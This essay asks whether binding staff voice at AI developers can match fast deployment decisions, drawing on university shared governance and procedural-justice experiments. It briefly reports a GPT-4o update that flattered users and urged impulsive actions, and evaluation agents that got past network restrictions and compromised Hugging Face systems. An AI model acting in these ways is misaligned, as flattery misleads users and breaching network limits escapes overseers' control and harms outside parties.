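# Can staff deliberation inside AI companies and institutions keep pace with fast deployment decisions?

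## What would a binding staff voice on AI deployment be?

Staff voice on AI deployment means any arrangement that lets the people who build or work with an AI system influence whether and how their employer puts it into use. It is binding when the law or the organisation's own procedures forbid management to ignore it. It can exist at AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, and at deploying institutions, the universities, hospitals and firms that adopt AI from a developer. In both, managers often have to decide quickly, and staff may know things about the system that managers do not. At a developer, these staff are researchers, engineers and safety specialists; at a deploying institution, they are the professionals who use the system.

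OpenAI faced such a decision in April 2025, when it had finished an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model before launch, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened next. Managers weighed the good results against the testers' impressions and decided to launch, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on a Thursday and ended on the Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. On Monday engineers began a full rollback, which took about a day.

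The testers' warning was a little less specific than it looks in hindsight. They worried about tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing had specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it either. A manager weighing a vague unease against favourable measurements had a reasonable case for going ahead. Still, the testers' doubts entered the decision only as evidence and did not delay it. A pause of a few days might have let someone design a test for their concern. If the concern had proved unfounded, users would have waited a few days longer for a better model.

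### Which decisions are at stake

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines a deployment decision as releasing an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service. A staff voice has to cover other decisions too, because some of the riskiest involve no release.

Public release is the most familiar kind of deployment, and how far a company can undo it depends on the form it takes. When a developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, it can restrict or withdraw that access, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. It can also release the model in stages. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An open-weight release can't be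 withdrawn in this way, because the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone can download and keep them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for postponing such a release, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*.

Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and this use attracts less notice than a public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) singles out using models to design, train or improve the next generation as potentially concerning. A company can pause internal use, as OpenAI did in August 2026 for activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But it is much harder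 to remove what a model has already contributed to its successor. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions on internal use than about public releases, and that some researchers suspect companies may largely lack internal rules for these decisions.

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some people at the two companies and in the wider research community are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If that is right, a staff vote on public release alone would not affect the main decision.

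Companies also decide what permissions to give AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without someone directing each one. Widening these permissions can mean letting an agent run longer or act with less human review. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) treats the share of model-generated changes that humans review, and how long models run without human steering, as signs of how large the risk may be. A company can widen permissions without a launch day, so staff may have no obvious moment to object. Revoking a permission doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

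Last, an employer may adopt a developer's system for its own work. It can usually stop using the system later, though this gets harder as staff reorganise their work around it. Stopping does not undo loan refusals the system has already made or diagnoses it has already influenced.

The kind of power staff need depends partly on whether a decision can be reversed. If managers can withdraw a system within a day, a quick way to stop it after launch may be enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions is meaningful only if someone can prevent or constrain them beforehand.

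### From being informed to holding a veto

Staff can have more or less say over the same decision. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on Friday and its safety staff object.

| Degree of voice | What staff can do | What happens to the Friday launch |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | See the relevant facts | Managers send the test results on Wednesday and launch on Friday |
| Being consulted | Exchange views with management | Managers hear the objection on Thursday and launch on Friday |
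| Advising with a written reply | Give a formal opinion and get reasons back | Managers launch on Friday and explain in writing why they disagreed |
| Delaying veto | Hold the decision for a fixed time, or until stated conditions are met | The launch waits ten days, or until someone runs a missing test |
| Joint decision | Give or withhold agreement | Nothing launches until both sides agree |
| Full veto | End the proposal | The model does not launch |

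A delaying veto is the weakest form of staff voice that binds an employer's decision. The forms above it in the table can be legally required, but the law then binds the employer only to a procedure. The European Union (2015), for example, defines "information" as data that an employer transmits so that employees' representatives can examine a matter, and "consultation" as an exchange of views and the establishment of dialogue. An employer that has conscientiously done both can still go ahead on its planned date. British company rules are similarly procedural. The UK Corporate Governance Code asks companies for a mechanism such as a workforce advisory panel or a designated director, and *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies can satisfy it with "hollow, tokenistic efforts".

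Dutch law shows how a staff voice can go from advisory to binding. A company must seek advice from its works council, a body that represents employees, on certain major decisions. If it departs from the advice, it must explain its reasons fully in writing, according to L&E Global, an alliance of employment law firms. That duty alone would leave the council's role advisory, but the company must also postpone the plan for one month. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, notes that the council can appeal within that time. Management can wait out the month, but it may have to defend itself in court.

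The clearest examples of the stronger degrees come from universities and engineering. In its survey of campuses, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP, 2021) used "joint authority" for areas where faculty and administration have equal influence, as when a union and an employer must both agree to a salary policy. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, controllers ask every station in turn, and one "no-go" holds the launch. That hold amounts to a full veto if nobody higher up can lift it.

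A staff voice is hard to make binding inside a company. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, since the company controls the board and can disband it. A contract can make an outside board's decisions binding, though the company would face at most contractual liability for a breach. Most binding staff voice inside a developer would therefore rest on a procedural rule, such as one that nobody ships without a sign-off, and would last only as long as the company kept that rule. Schuett and colleagues also discuss overrides, in which a higher body decides to go ahead despite an objection. A contract might let the company's directors overrule the ethics board only by the same voting majority that the ethics board had reached. The voice stays binding on those terms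 because management can't easily override it, but it would be only advisory if any executive could override it by email.

Staff's formal powers can also differ from their real ones. The AAUP asked respondents to describe actual practice, partly because university regulations sometimes contain "lofty pronouncements" that may not be followed. Staff at AI developers may have the opposite mismatch, with few formal powers but a good deal of leverage. A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* argues that people who can build leading models are so scarce that losing them could be fatal to a company. The same commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release. This leverage works when many people threaten to leave at once, which makes it poorly suited to resolving a doubt about an update due within days.

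### Latency, legitimacy and capture

Decision latency is the time from a proposal being ready for decision to a decision that people can act on. Whoever declares the proposal ready has a little power, because they decide when that time starts. Latency varies widely. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update, saw it fail and withdrew it in less than a week, while the Dutch waiting period is a month. Meeting rules alone can determine how long a decision takes. Schuett and colleagues report that Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, requires at least eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person but normally only two days for a remote one. The ethics board of Axon, a company that sells technology to police forces, had two official meetings a year.

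A committee that can meet within the hour is of limited use if the evidence takes two months to arrive. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. As a remedy, they propose that developers publish how long each model took to build alongside how long an independent team took to check it.

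A decision is legitimate when even people who disagree with it accept that it was made in the right way. A researcher who loses an argument over a launch, but was properly heard and saw the reasons for the decision, may go on working on the product in good conscience. By contrast, Mills found employees who fear that executives will choose profits over safety, and several who think executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. People who believe this will tend to distrust even sound decisions.

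Capture occurs, even without bribery, when a body meant to check management comes to depend on it or serve it. Schuett and colleagues observe that members of an internal board have little protection if they press for unwelcome measures, and they will presumably want good relations with the same managers next year. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension.

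These three conflict. Hearing more people can make a decision easier to accept, but it takes longer. It can also prevent a decision, since a board that needs a high quorum or a large majority may fail to adopt anything. A deadlock favours management if a launch goes ahead unless staff object in time, but it blocks the launch if a positive vote is required.

The obvious ways to speed up a staff body can also weaken it. A small deployment committee decides faster than a large assembly, but executives can more easily choose three members than win over thirty. Exemptions for urgent cases also save time, but Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that exceptions can grow until they cover the parts that matter. Yet executives may bypass a body that is too slow. Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Schuett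 and colleagues do not attribute this to the board's meeting schedule, though a company can easily announce a product between twice-yearly meetings.

The size of the trade-off between staff power and speed is disputed. The Brookings commentary holds that companies that share power with staff can build faster if they structure the arrangement well. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further, claiming that surgeons, pilots and auditors are not slowed down by having to sign their names to decisions. Taken literally, that is hard to believe, since a pre-flight checklist takes time. Airlines accept the delay because it is short and predictable, and this is a more promising model for AI developers than the idea that checking takes no time.

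### How far the university comparison goes

Universities have long worked on this problem. Their arrangement, shared governance, divides decisions among a governing board, an administration and the faculty, who often deliberate and vote through an elected faculty senate. Like an AI developer, a university depends on the judgement of the experts it employs, while final legal authority rests with other people. Under the AAUP's 1966 *Statement on Government of Colleges and Universities*, the board keeps that authority but should overrule the faculty on academic matters only in exceptional circumstances, and should give its reasons. The comparison is closer still for institutions that deploy AI, some of which are universities.

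The comparison between universities and AI developers weakens in several places, beginning with money and competition. Universities compete too, but one that delays a new degree by a semester rarely loses the field to a rival, whereas AI developers work on a timescale of weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that it had no need to slow down, while both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic has since delayed training a model for security reasons, according to its spokesperson in Mills's report, so restraint is possible. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues fairly note, each company can slow only its own work. A staff body that delays a launch therefore has to consider what competitors will do in the meantime.

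Staff at a developer may also be unable to disclose the test results behind their objection, whereas professors can usually argue about a curriculum in public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that internal use lacks the external accountability that public scrutiny brings to released products. An internal body would therefore have to earn trust without showing most people its evidence.

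Many professors have tenure, which protects them against dismissal without cause; 87 percent of the four-year institutions that the AAUP studied in 2021 had a tenure system. AI developers' employees generally have no such protection, and many own shares in the company whose launch they would be judging. The Brookings commentary describes the line between worker and owner at AI companies as a gradient, and mentions pay packages of $5 million or more a year for standout researchers. People in that position can afford to resign on principle, but they also stand to lose a great deal if a delay lowers the share price, so staff would not necessarily vote for caution.

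The comparison is weakest on harm to outsiders. A poor curriculum mostly hurts the university's own students, but a flawed model can hurt people who have no connection with the company. Hugging Face, for example, had no vote on how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Shared governance inside a developer could make a release legitimate to its staff and still leave everyone else without a say. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask separately who outside the organisation checks a decision and what they can do when they disagree.

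## How do universities share decisions with faculty, and why are the results accepted?

Shared governance in the United States rests largely on the 1966 Statement, which no legislature passed. The AAUP wrote it jointly with the American Council on Education, which represents institutions, and the Association of Governing Boards, which represents trustees. Only the AAUP formally adopted it. The other two called it a significant step forward and commended it to their members. The AAU, an association of research universities, still refers readers to it. A board does not break the law merely by ignoring the Statement, although a union contract can make a senate's responsibilities enforceable, according to the AAUP's *In Defense of an Independent and Representative Faculty Voice* (2025).

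### Weight according to responsibility

The Statement has no formula for dividing votes. How much a group's view should count depends on its responsibility for the matter at hand. Faculty have primary responsibility for the curriculum, teaching methods, research and "faculty status", which covers appointments, promotions, tenure and dismissals. The Statement justifies this on the grounds that scholars in a field are best able to judge their colleagues' work in it. The board has the main responsibility for finding and looking after the university's money, but the Statement calls for faculty, president and board all to take part in long-range planning and budgeting. It also calls for the board and the faculty to search for a new president together.

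The "exceptional circumstances" rule for overriding the faculty on academic matters also applies to a president using power delegated by the board. For appointments and other questions of faculty status, the AAUP and its partners used stricter wording, asking for "compelling reasons which should be stated in detail". The faculty should then have a chance to reconsider and send its views back. The board can still overrule the faculty again after reading the reply, but it has to justify its decision to people who know the subject better than it does and will recognise a weak reason.

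The Statement also allows budgets, staffing, the policies of other bodies and "the time element" to limit how far a university follows faculty advice, but it does not define how little time is too little. An AI developer that copied the time limitation into its release policy would give its managers a reason to override staff before almost every launch.

Suppose a biology department wants to start a master's degree in genomics. Committees differ from campus to campus, but under the Statement's rules the proposal would go roughly like this:

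| Stage | What a "no" does |
|---|---|
| The department's faculty vote on the proposal | Normally ends it, since the curriculum is the faculty's responsibility |
| The faculty senate reviews the academic case | Binds, unless the president or board finds exceptional circumstances and gives reasons |
| Faculty, president and board consider the cost | A "no" from the faculty only advises |
| The president reviews the proposal | Binds for the time being, but should be rare on academic grounds and come with reasons |
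| The board takes the final decision | Binds in law, though the faculty may reconsider and send its views back |

Faculty have more power than the table suggests, because they also set the requirements for a degree and decide which students have met them. A board could legally create a genomics degree that the biologists had rejected, but it would need the same biologists to run it. Staff at an AI developer have less of this leverage when a release is due, because a few willing people can presumably launch a model once others have trained it. A university board can still stop a degree by refusing to fund it, without disputing its academic merits.

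### Canadian senates have the law behind them

The faculty's academic powers are more secure at Canadian universities. In 1906 a royal commission on the University of Toronto recommended that a board of respected citizens run administrative affairs and that a senate made up mostly of senior scholars and academic administrators run academic ones. By the 1950s almost every Canadian university had some version of this arrangement, according to *The Academic Senate and University Governance in Canada* (Jones, Shanahan and Goyan, 2004). *Academic Senates and University Governance in Canada* (Pennock, Jones and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 38 universities that have both bodies and found that legislation defined the senate's membership or role, at least in part, at 32 of them. If the legislature gave a power to the senate, the board cannot take it back by its own resolution.

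Jones and colleagues also listed the powers that each university's rules explicitly gave its senate. Of 38 senates, 89 percent could approve courses and set admission standards, and 84 percent could confer degrees. At most of these universities, the senate's rejection of the genomics degree would therefore be binding on the academic question. Creating a new department generally also requires the board's approval.

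Here too, money limits what the academic body can do. Legislation gave only seven of the senates an explicit role in the budget. One senate secretary, the official who supports a senate's work, told Jones and colleagues that in hard times attention shifts to finance and power moves to the board, even though the senate's formal powers stay the same. Pennock and colleagues found one university that guards against this by requiring a two-thirds majority of its board to pass a budget the senate has not approved. A company could adopt a similar rule for overriding its safety staff without giving them a full veto.

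Many senate members doubt that their senates are powerful, despite the senates' statutory powers. In a 1999–2000 survey by Jones and colleagues, 44 percent of the 869 respondents agreed that their senate was an effective decision-making body, and 60 percent said it mainly approved decisions made elsewhere. *Challenges and Opportunities for Collegial Governance at Canadian Universities* (Pennock, Jones and colleagues, 2016) reports a second survey, in which the figures were 51 and 68 percent. Only 373 members responded to it, 23 percent of those invited, so the changes may not mean much. The second survey shows a clearer gap between principle and practice, with 92 percent thinking the senate should be the final authority on major academic policies and 66 percent thinking it was.

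People's answers also depended on their role. Pennock and colleagues found that 65 percent of senior administrators thought their senate asked administrators tough questions, but only 33 percent of undergraduate members did. The university president chairs most of these senates, which may discourage such questions.

### What senates do when they decide little

Many members think their senate mostly confirms other people's decisions, yet universities keep their senates. Robert Birnbaum, an American scholar of higher education, addressed this in a 1987 conference paper, *The latent organizational functions of the academic senate*, subtitled "why senates don't work but won't go away". Latent functions are useful effects that are not part of a body's official purpose. Jones and colleagues summarise several, drawing on Birnbaum's 1989 version and earlier work by Baldridge and others. A senate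 symbolises the university's commitment to professional values and gives its members status. Administrators can send it awkward issues, knowing a decision will take some time, or blame it for failures elsewhere. Its rituals also make the university more stable, partly by making it harder to change quickly.

The Canadian surveys fit this account fairly well. In the first, 65 percent of members called their senate an important forum for discussion, many more than called it effective. But latent functions do not fully explain why senates last, because the law requires many of the Canadian ones.

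Some of these functions also serve administrators better than faculty. A dean who wants to bury a proposal can send it to a committee that takes months to reply. Managers at an AI developer could similarly refer a safety objection to a staff council and release the model before the council responds. A delaying veto would prevent this, because the launch would have to wait until the objection was resolved.

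### Birnbaum's argument from fair procedure

Birnbaum (2003) argues in *The End of Shared Governance* that any system of governance has to produce good decisions and get people to accept them as legitimate. Universities have particular trouble showing that a decision was good, because their goals are vague and their results are hard to measure. If a university funds a genomics degree instead of hiring two more chemists, nobody may be able to tell five years later whether that was the better use of the money. People therefore look at how the university made the decision, and one made "in the right way" is more likely to seem legitimate.

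Birnbaum relies here on research into procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind, whom Birnbaum quotes, concluded in 1992 that whether a decision favours people plays "only a minor role" in whether they consider it legitimate. They found that it matters more whether people see the authority as neutral and well-meaning, and believe that it regards them as full members of the group.

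Having a say in decisions is partly a sign of such membership. Birnbaum cites Michael Cohen and James March's hypothesis that most people in a college, most of the time, care more about having others acknowledge their importance than about the content of a decision. As a thought experiment, Birnbaum asks how many professors would choose a promotion without a pay rise over a pay rise without a promotion. Participation also builds trust, because professors and administrators who have sat on the same committees already know each other when the next dispute begins.

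Birnbaum argues that formal rules achieve little of this by themselves. "Hard" governance, meaning structures and regulations, works only when it agrees with "soft" governance, the habits and expectations that people learn from colleagues. Fairness here is whatever the members of the group believe it to be. This is discouraging for an AI developer. Its lawyers could draft a constitution for a staff senate in a week, but employees would still have to learn from experience whether managers respect it.

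Birnbaum limits his argument for shared governance to "academic" institutions, which treat education as an end in itself. He sees no compelling reason for it at a profit-making business such as the University of Phoenix, where part-time instructors teach centrally planned material. A commercial AI developer also sells a product for profit, but its researchers create the model and hold much of the knowledge needed to judge it, whereas Phoenix's instructors did not design what they taught. Birnbaum also describes shared governance as giving a role to people with expertise in an institution's "core technology", which a developer's researchers have. His reasons for involving such people seem to apply to some profit-making companies, even though he excludes them.

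There is little direct evidence from universities. Kezar and Eckel found that scholars had written very little about university governance over three decades. Much of the procedural justice research that Birnbaum cites comes from legal settings. Whether this research supports his argument depends on what the psychologists measured.

### What the experiments found

Much of this research concerns voice, the chance to give an opinion to whoever is deciding. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and a performance goal. Some students could comment before the experimenter settled the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented too late to affect the goal still thought it fairer than those who couldn't comment did.

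The opportunity to speak may make a procedure seem fairer even to people who stay silent. *Action or opportunity* reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they found the procedure, while actually speaking did not. Tyler and Lind would attribute this to what the invitation implies about a person's standing. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that having voice makes people think they will get what they want. If that accounts for much of the effect on perceived fairness, the effect may fade among employees who repeatedly see managers reject their advice.

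People can also think a procedure is fair and still refuse to accept the result. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, measured both reactions in 27 experiments in Sweden, 18 with imaginary scenarios and nine in the field. In the field experiments, they gave high school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. They randomly assigned each class a way of deciding, such as a direct vote or a decision by experts. Each class discussed the choice, usually for about twenty minutes. Afterwards the students rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

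Across the 27 experiments, getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance about twice as strongly as the procedure did. One of the scenarios shows how a procedure's effect can shrink before it reaches acceptance. Researchers asked 312 adult travellers at Gothenburg's central station to imagine that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools. Some read that residents had voted on the ban, and others read that expert officials had decided.

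Esaiasson and colleagues then estimated each step, with procedure, outcome and perceived fairness all on scales from 0 to 1. A vote instead of an expert decision raised perceived fairness by 0.285. Moving from the bottom to the top of the fairness scale raised acceptance by 0.378. The effect of a vote on acceptance by way of fairness is the product of the two:

0.285 × 0.378 ≈ 0.11

A tiny direct effect in the other direction reduced the better procedure's total effect on acceptance to about 0.10. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by about 0.40, partly because people who got their way also thought the procedure was fairer. People noticed and valued a better procedure, but it raised acceptance far less than winning did. Esaiasson and colleagues also found no sign across their data that perceived fairness made losing in particular easier to accept.

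*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports the same pattern in two survey experiments in the general population, in which people found a decision much more acceptable if it had gone their way.

The conflict with Tyler and Lind is smaller than it looks, because the two sides were partly measuring different things. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) note that the fairness of an outcome matters more for people's satisfaction with the result, while the fairness of the procedure matters more for their opinion of the institution behind it. A safety researcher who loses an argument over a launch may still think the launch was wrong but trust the process enough to bring the next objection to it. An employer makes many decisions with the same staff, so this trust may matter more than agreement on any one of them. The Swedish experiments could not capture it well, because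 each class made one decision under rules set by researchers it had no lasting relationship with. Birnbaum's argument is plausible as a claim about trust in an institution over many years, but there is much weaker support for the claim that losers will be content with a decision because colleagues made it properly.

The experiments also give some support to the rule that a board should explain an override. Bies's *Beyond 'Voice'* points to evidence that people judge a procedure fairer when the decision-maker justifies the decision, and that this effect is separate from that of having a say. Careful listening by managers therefore does not replace explaining why they decided to launch.

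### When a hearing pacifies

If people feel fairly treated even when their comments can't change anything, managers can easily use consultation to quiet opposition. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" and warns that the wish for it leaves people open to manipulation. For example, the students who commented after the experimenter had settled their goal had no influence over it, but still felt better treated because they had been asked.

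But the Swedish results weaken both this worry and Birnbaum's hopes. If a fair procedure does little to make people accept a decision they oppose, a sham one shouldn't do much either. People also sometimes recognize a sham. When Pennock and colleagues asked Canadian senate members an open question about problems in governance, 12 of them mentioned rubber-stamping. The answers included a suggestion that administrators staged consultations to create an illusion of faculty input.

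Asking staff whether they feel heard is therefore a poor way to find out whether they have a binding voice. It is better to check whether their objections have delayed or changed any decisions. OpenAI heard from expert testers who felt that something was off about its GPT-4o update, but it launched the update without a delay.

### Whom a staff body represents

A senate with real power may still represent only part of the faculty. According to the AAUP, 68 percent of faculty members at American colleges and universities have contingent appointments, meaning jobs outside the tenure system, and some senates exclude them. The AAUP concedes that the other 32 percent cannot claim to represent the whole faculty. It wants senates to admit many more contingent members and to protect them from retaliation, since they don't have tenure. Nearly all members of a staff body at an AI developer would lack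 that protection too. The body would also have to decide whether contractors who test the models get a vote.

Students depend on the curriculum more directly than anyone, but the AAUP and its partners admitted in their 1966 statement that students had no significant voice in governing universities. The statement itself discussed students in a closing note instead of a main section. In Canada, students made up 18 percent of senate members in the study by Jones and colleagues, but only 32 percent of the student members who responded thought they influenced the senate's decisions.

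Elected members see themselves as more than delegates of the people who chose them. Of the members Jones and colleagues surveyed, 95 percent said they were there to represent the interests of the university as a whole. In response to another question, 68 percent agreed that they should serve the broader society, and 54 percent a specific constituency. But only 49 percent thought it was clear on most issues what the university's interest required. Senate secretaries also reported members using academic questions to advance their own group. AI researchers on a deployment committee might sincerely want to protect the public and still disagree about how, or confuse the public's interest with their own team's, and outsiders could not vote them out for getting it wrong.

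Canadian universities rely on their governing boards, not just their senates, for public legitimacy. Most board members come from outside the university, and Pennock and colleagues describe the board's role as representing the public interest. How well boards do this is debatable. The 2025 Texas law that made public universities' senates advisory cited the interests of "taxpayers", but the AAUP called it farcical to think that board members who rarely set foot on campus know what is best for it.

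Procedural justice for staff cannot easily make up for the public's absence. In Tyler and Lind's account, people accept an authority's decisions because of how it treats them. Someone harmed by a newly released AI model had no hearing before the launch, and a fair hearing for the company's researchers gives that person little reason to accept the harm. Staff review might still have prevented the harm if an engineer who understood the danger had managed to stop the release. That would have improved the decision, and it is a good reason to give engineers power, but it would not have given the public a say. A company board would not ordinarily do so either, since, as the AAUP notes, corporate governance exists to represent shareholders. A developer that set up a staff senate under such a board would still have nobody whose job was to represent the public.

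## Does shared governance slow universities down, and is the delay worth it?

University leaders have complained for decades that shared governance takes too long. The Association of Governing Boards (AGB), which had commended the 1966 Statement to its members, issued a more critical statement in 1998. Birnbaum quotes its main charge, that many board members, professors and presidents think internal governance has become "so cumbersome that timely decisions are difficult to make". AGB added that small factions could often delay decisions. In its draft, AGB also complained of "lowest common denominator" decisions, according to In Trust's *Changing scenes*. AGB wanted boards to reassert their final authority, make clear who may decide what, and set deadlines.

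Presidents tend to declare their support for shared governance and then complain that it is slow. Ben Sasse, then president of the University of Florida, told its faculty senate that he was "a big believer" in shared governance but that it can slow decisions down, according to The Alligator's *UF Faculty Senate proposes shared governance resolution* (2023). Raynard Kington, then president of Grinnell College, described it to Higher Ed Dive as "a process that discourages decision-making", partly because it is slow.

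Other critics want to replace shared governance. *Delegated Governance Is a More Innovative, Strategic Way to Manage Institutions* blames the division of power between board, president and faculty for "glacially slow decision-making". But it also says that boards and presidents share very little power with faculty in practice. Both claims could be true if universities consult faculty at length and then ignore their answers. In that case, the faculty's power would not be causing the delay, and removing it would save little time.

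A newer criticism concerns responsibility more than speed. In a May 2026 op-ed, summarised in Northeastern University's *CPS Faculty Member Challenges Higher Ed to Rethink Who's in Charge* (2026), Liebowitz argues that shared governance spreads authority so widely that nobody can be held responsible for the results. Kington put it more bluntly, saying, "You can't hold a committee accountable." Speeding up a senate would not answer this objection, because a quick committee would have the same fault.

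### The reply from Birnbaum and Bok

Birnbaum thinks the complaint about speed depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that universities have responded too slowly to the world around them. Critics seldom give examples, and Birnbaum lists several counterexamples, including joint programmes with industry, external degrees and new courses for almost every emerging profession. The second is that speed is an advantage for a university, which is doubtful because a process that speeds up good decisions also speeds up bad ones.

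Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard whom Birnbaum quotes, looked at universities' commercial ventures. He found it much easier to point to costly decisions that impatient administrators made alone, such as "ill-advised Internet ventures or grandiose athletic projects", than to opportunities lost because the faculty took too long.

This comparison is probably a little unfair to the critics, because a partnership that never happened while a committee was still discussing it may leave no trace, unlike a failed internet venture, which shows up in the budget and angers trustees. Bok's examples show that haste can be expensive, but they can't establish that delay does little harm. In a later essay for AGB, Bok conceded that some senates had delayed or completely stalled worthwhile plans through "interminable debates".

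That essay also reports a survey that offered presidents a list of 17 common frustrations. "Unresponsive governance procedures" ranked 14th among heads of public doctoral universities, 12th at community colleges, ninth at comprehensive universities and sixth at private doctoral universities. In a separate survey of governance, Gabriel Kaplan found that few administrators considered faculty participation a significant obstacle. AGB's *Shared Governance* found that most presidents and board members thought the system worked adequately but could be more effective. These surveys make it hard to believe that most presidents feel paralysed. But they don't measure delay, and a president who has learned to work around the senate might also rank governance low on a list of frustrations.

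### Where the days go

Much of the time that a proposal spends in a university is spent waiting for a meeting. Suppose the biology department's plan for a genomics degree has to pass a committee that meets every T days. If the plan arrives on a random day, it waits T/2 days on average for the next meeting. At each meeting, the committee sends it back for changes with probability r, and each return costs another T days. The expected number of returns is r + r² + r³ and so on, which adds up to r/(1 − r). The average wait at this committee is therefore:

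T/2 + T·r/(1 − r)

With monthly meetings (T = 30) and a one-in-four chance of the plan being sent back (r = 0.25), the wait is 15 + 10 = 25 days. If the plan must pass four such bodies in sequence, it waits 100 days, not counting review time. A single body that met every day would delay it by less than a day.

The formula leaves out revisions that miss the next meeting, full committee agendas and the summer break, all of which would make the real wait longer. It also assumes that nobody rejects the plan outright or withdraws it. But it treats a revised plan as no more likely to pass than a new one, which may overstate the wait.

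The same four reviews can take very different amounts of time depending on the calendar. In the table, the chance of a return is always one in four.

| Arrangement | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Four monthly bodies in sequence, with unrelated calendars | 100 days |
| The same four in sequence, each meeting a week after the previous one | 76 days |
| Four fortnightly bodies in sequence | 47 days |
| Four monthly bodies that meet on the same day and review the plan in parallel | 45 days |
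| One body that meets daily | 0.8 days |

The parallel arrangement saves less time if a body that has approved the plan must review it again after another body asks for changes. Still, a university could cut the wait by more than half without taking away anyone's vote. An AI developer that gave its staff the faculty's powers would have no reason to adopt the faculty's monthly meeting schedule.

Higher Ed Dive calls the usual arrangement the "serial" model, in which one committee reaches a consensus and passes the matter up to the next. Drake University took a year and a half to change its general education curriculum. When the board chair asked why, David Maxwell, then the president, replied that the faculty senate met only once a month, an answer he later called the stupidest thing he had ever said to the chair. Monthly meetings could account for all 18 months only if the plan went before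 the senate about 18 times, so much of the time probably went on drafting, arguing or waiting for other committees.

Few measurements of approval times have been published. One set comes from the University of Kentucky, where trustees wanted to change the senate's role in 2024. Professors there criticised an analysis by a working group and the consulting firm Deloitte for making shared governance look bloated and inefficient (Zahneis, 2024). Deloitte had based its presentation on interviews. Hollie Swanson, the faculty's representative on the board, asked whether anyone had data suggesting that Kentucky approved courses more slowly than others, according to the Lexington Herald-Leader's *UK wrong to blame institutional sloth on faculty decisions* (2024).

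The University of Kentucky Senate (2024) then reported in its own defence that its approval steps took an average of 117 days between 2016 and 2023, including time in councils and committees. Approval by the regional accreditor and the state's higher education council took about 77 more. The senate therefore accounted for about 60 percent of the 194 days, and a university that abolished its senate would still wait about 11 weeks for outside approval. The senate also handled 787 curricular and programme matters in a single year, which suggests that most needed little debate.

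These are one university's figures, and the senate published them to support its side of the dispute. An average also doesn't show whether a few proposals took years. Without matching figures from other universities, nobody could answer Swanson's question. The trustees approved new decision-making rules anyway, after the senate had voted no confidence in the president, 58 to 24, according to the Hoptown Chronicle's *University of Kentucky trustees give final OK to new decision-making rules* (2024).

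### Why debates wander

Even when a committee meets, it may fail to decide. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen offered an explanation in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), which applies to what they called organised anarchies. Universities were their favourite example. *Meeting Today's Governance Challenges* (Kezar and Eckel, 2004) describes the three features of such organisations. Their goals are unclear or conflict with each other. Their members do not fully understand how their methods produce results; few universities could explain exactly how their teaching produces an educated person. And their participants keep changing, so one senate meeting may be crowded and the next may lack a quorum.

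In an organisation like this, problems, solutions, people and occasions for making a decision arrive more or less independently. An open decision works like a rubbish bin, and people throw in whatever concerns they have at the time. The discussion of the genomics degree, for example, starts with that one degree, but a chemist uses it to raise the shortage of laboratory space, a historian asks why the university keeps hiring scientists, and someone else wants to talk about teaching assistants' pay. They all have a point, and this may be the only meeting that month where anyone will listen to them.

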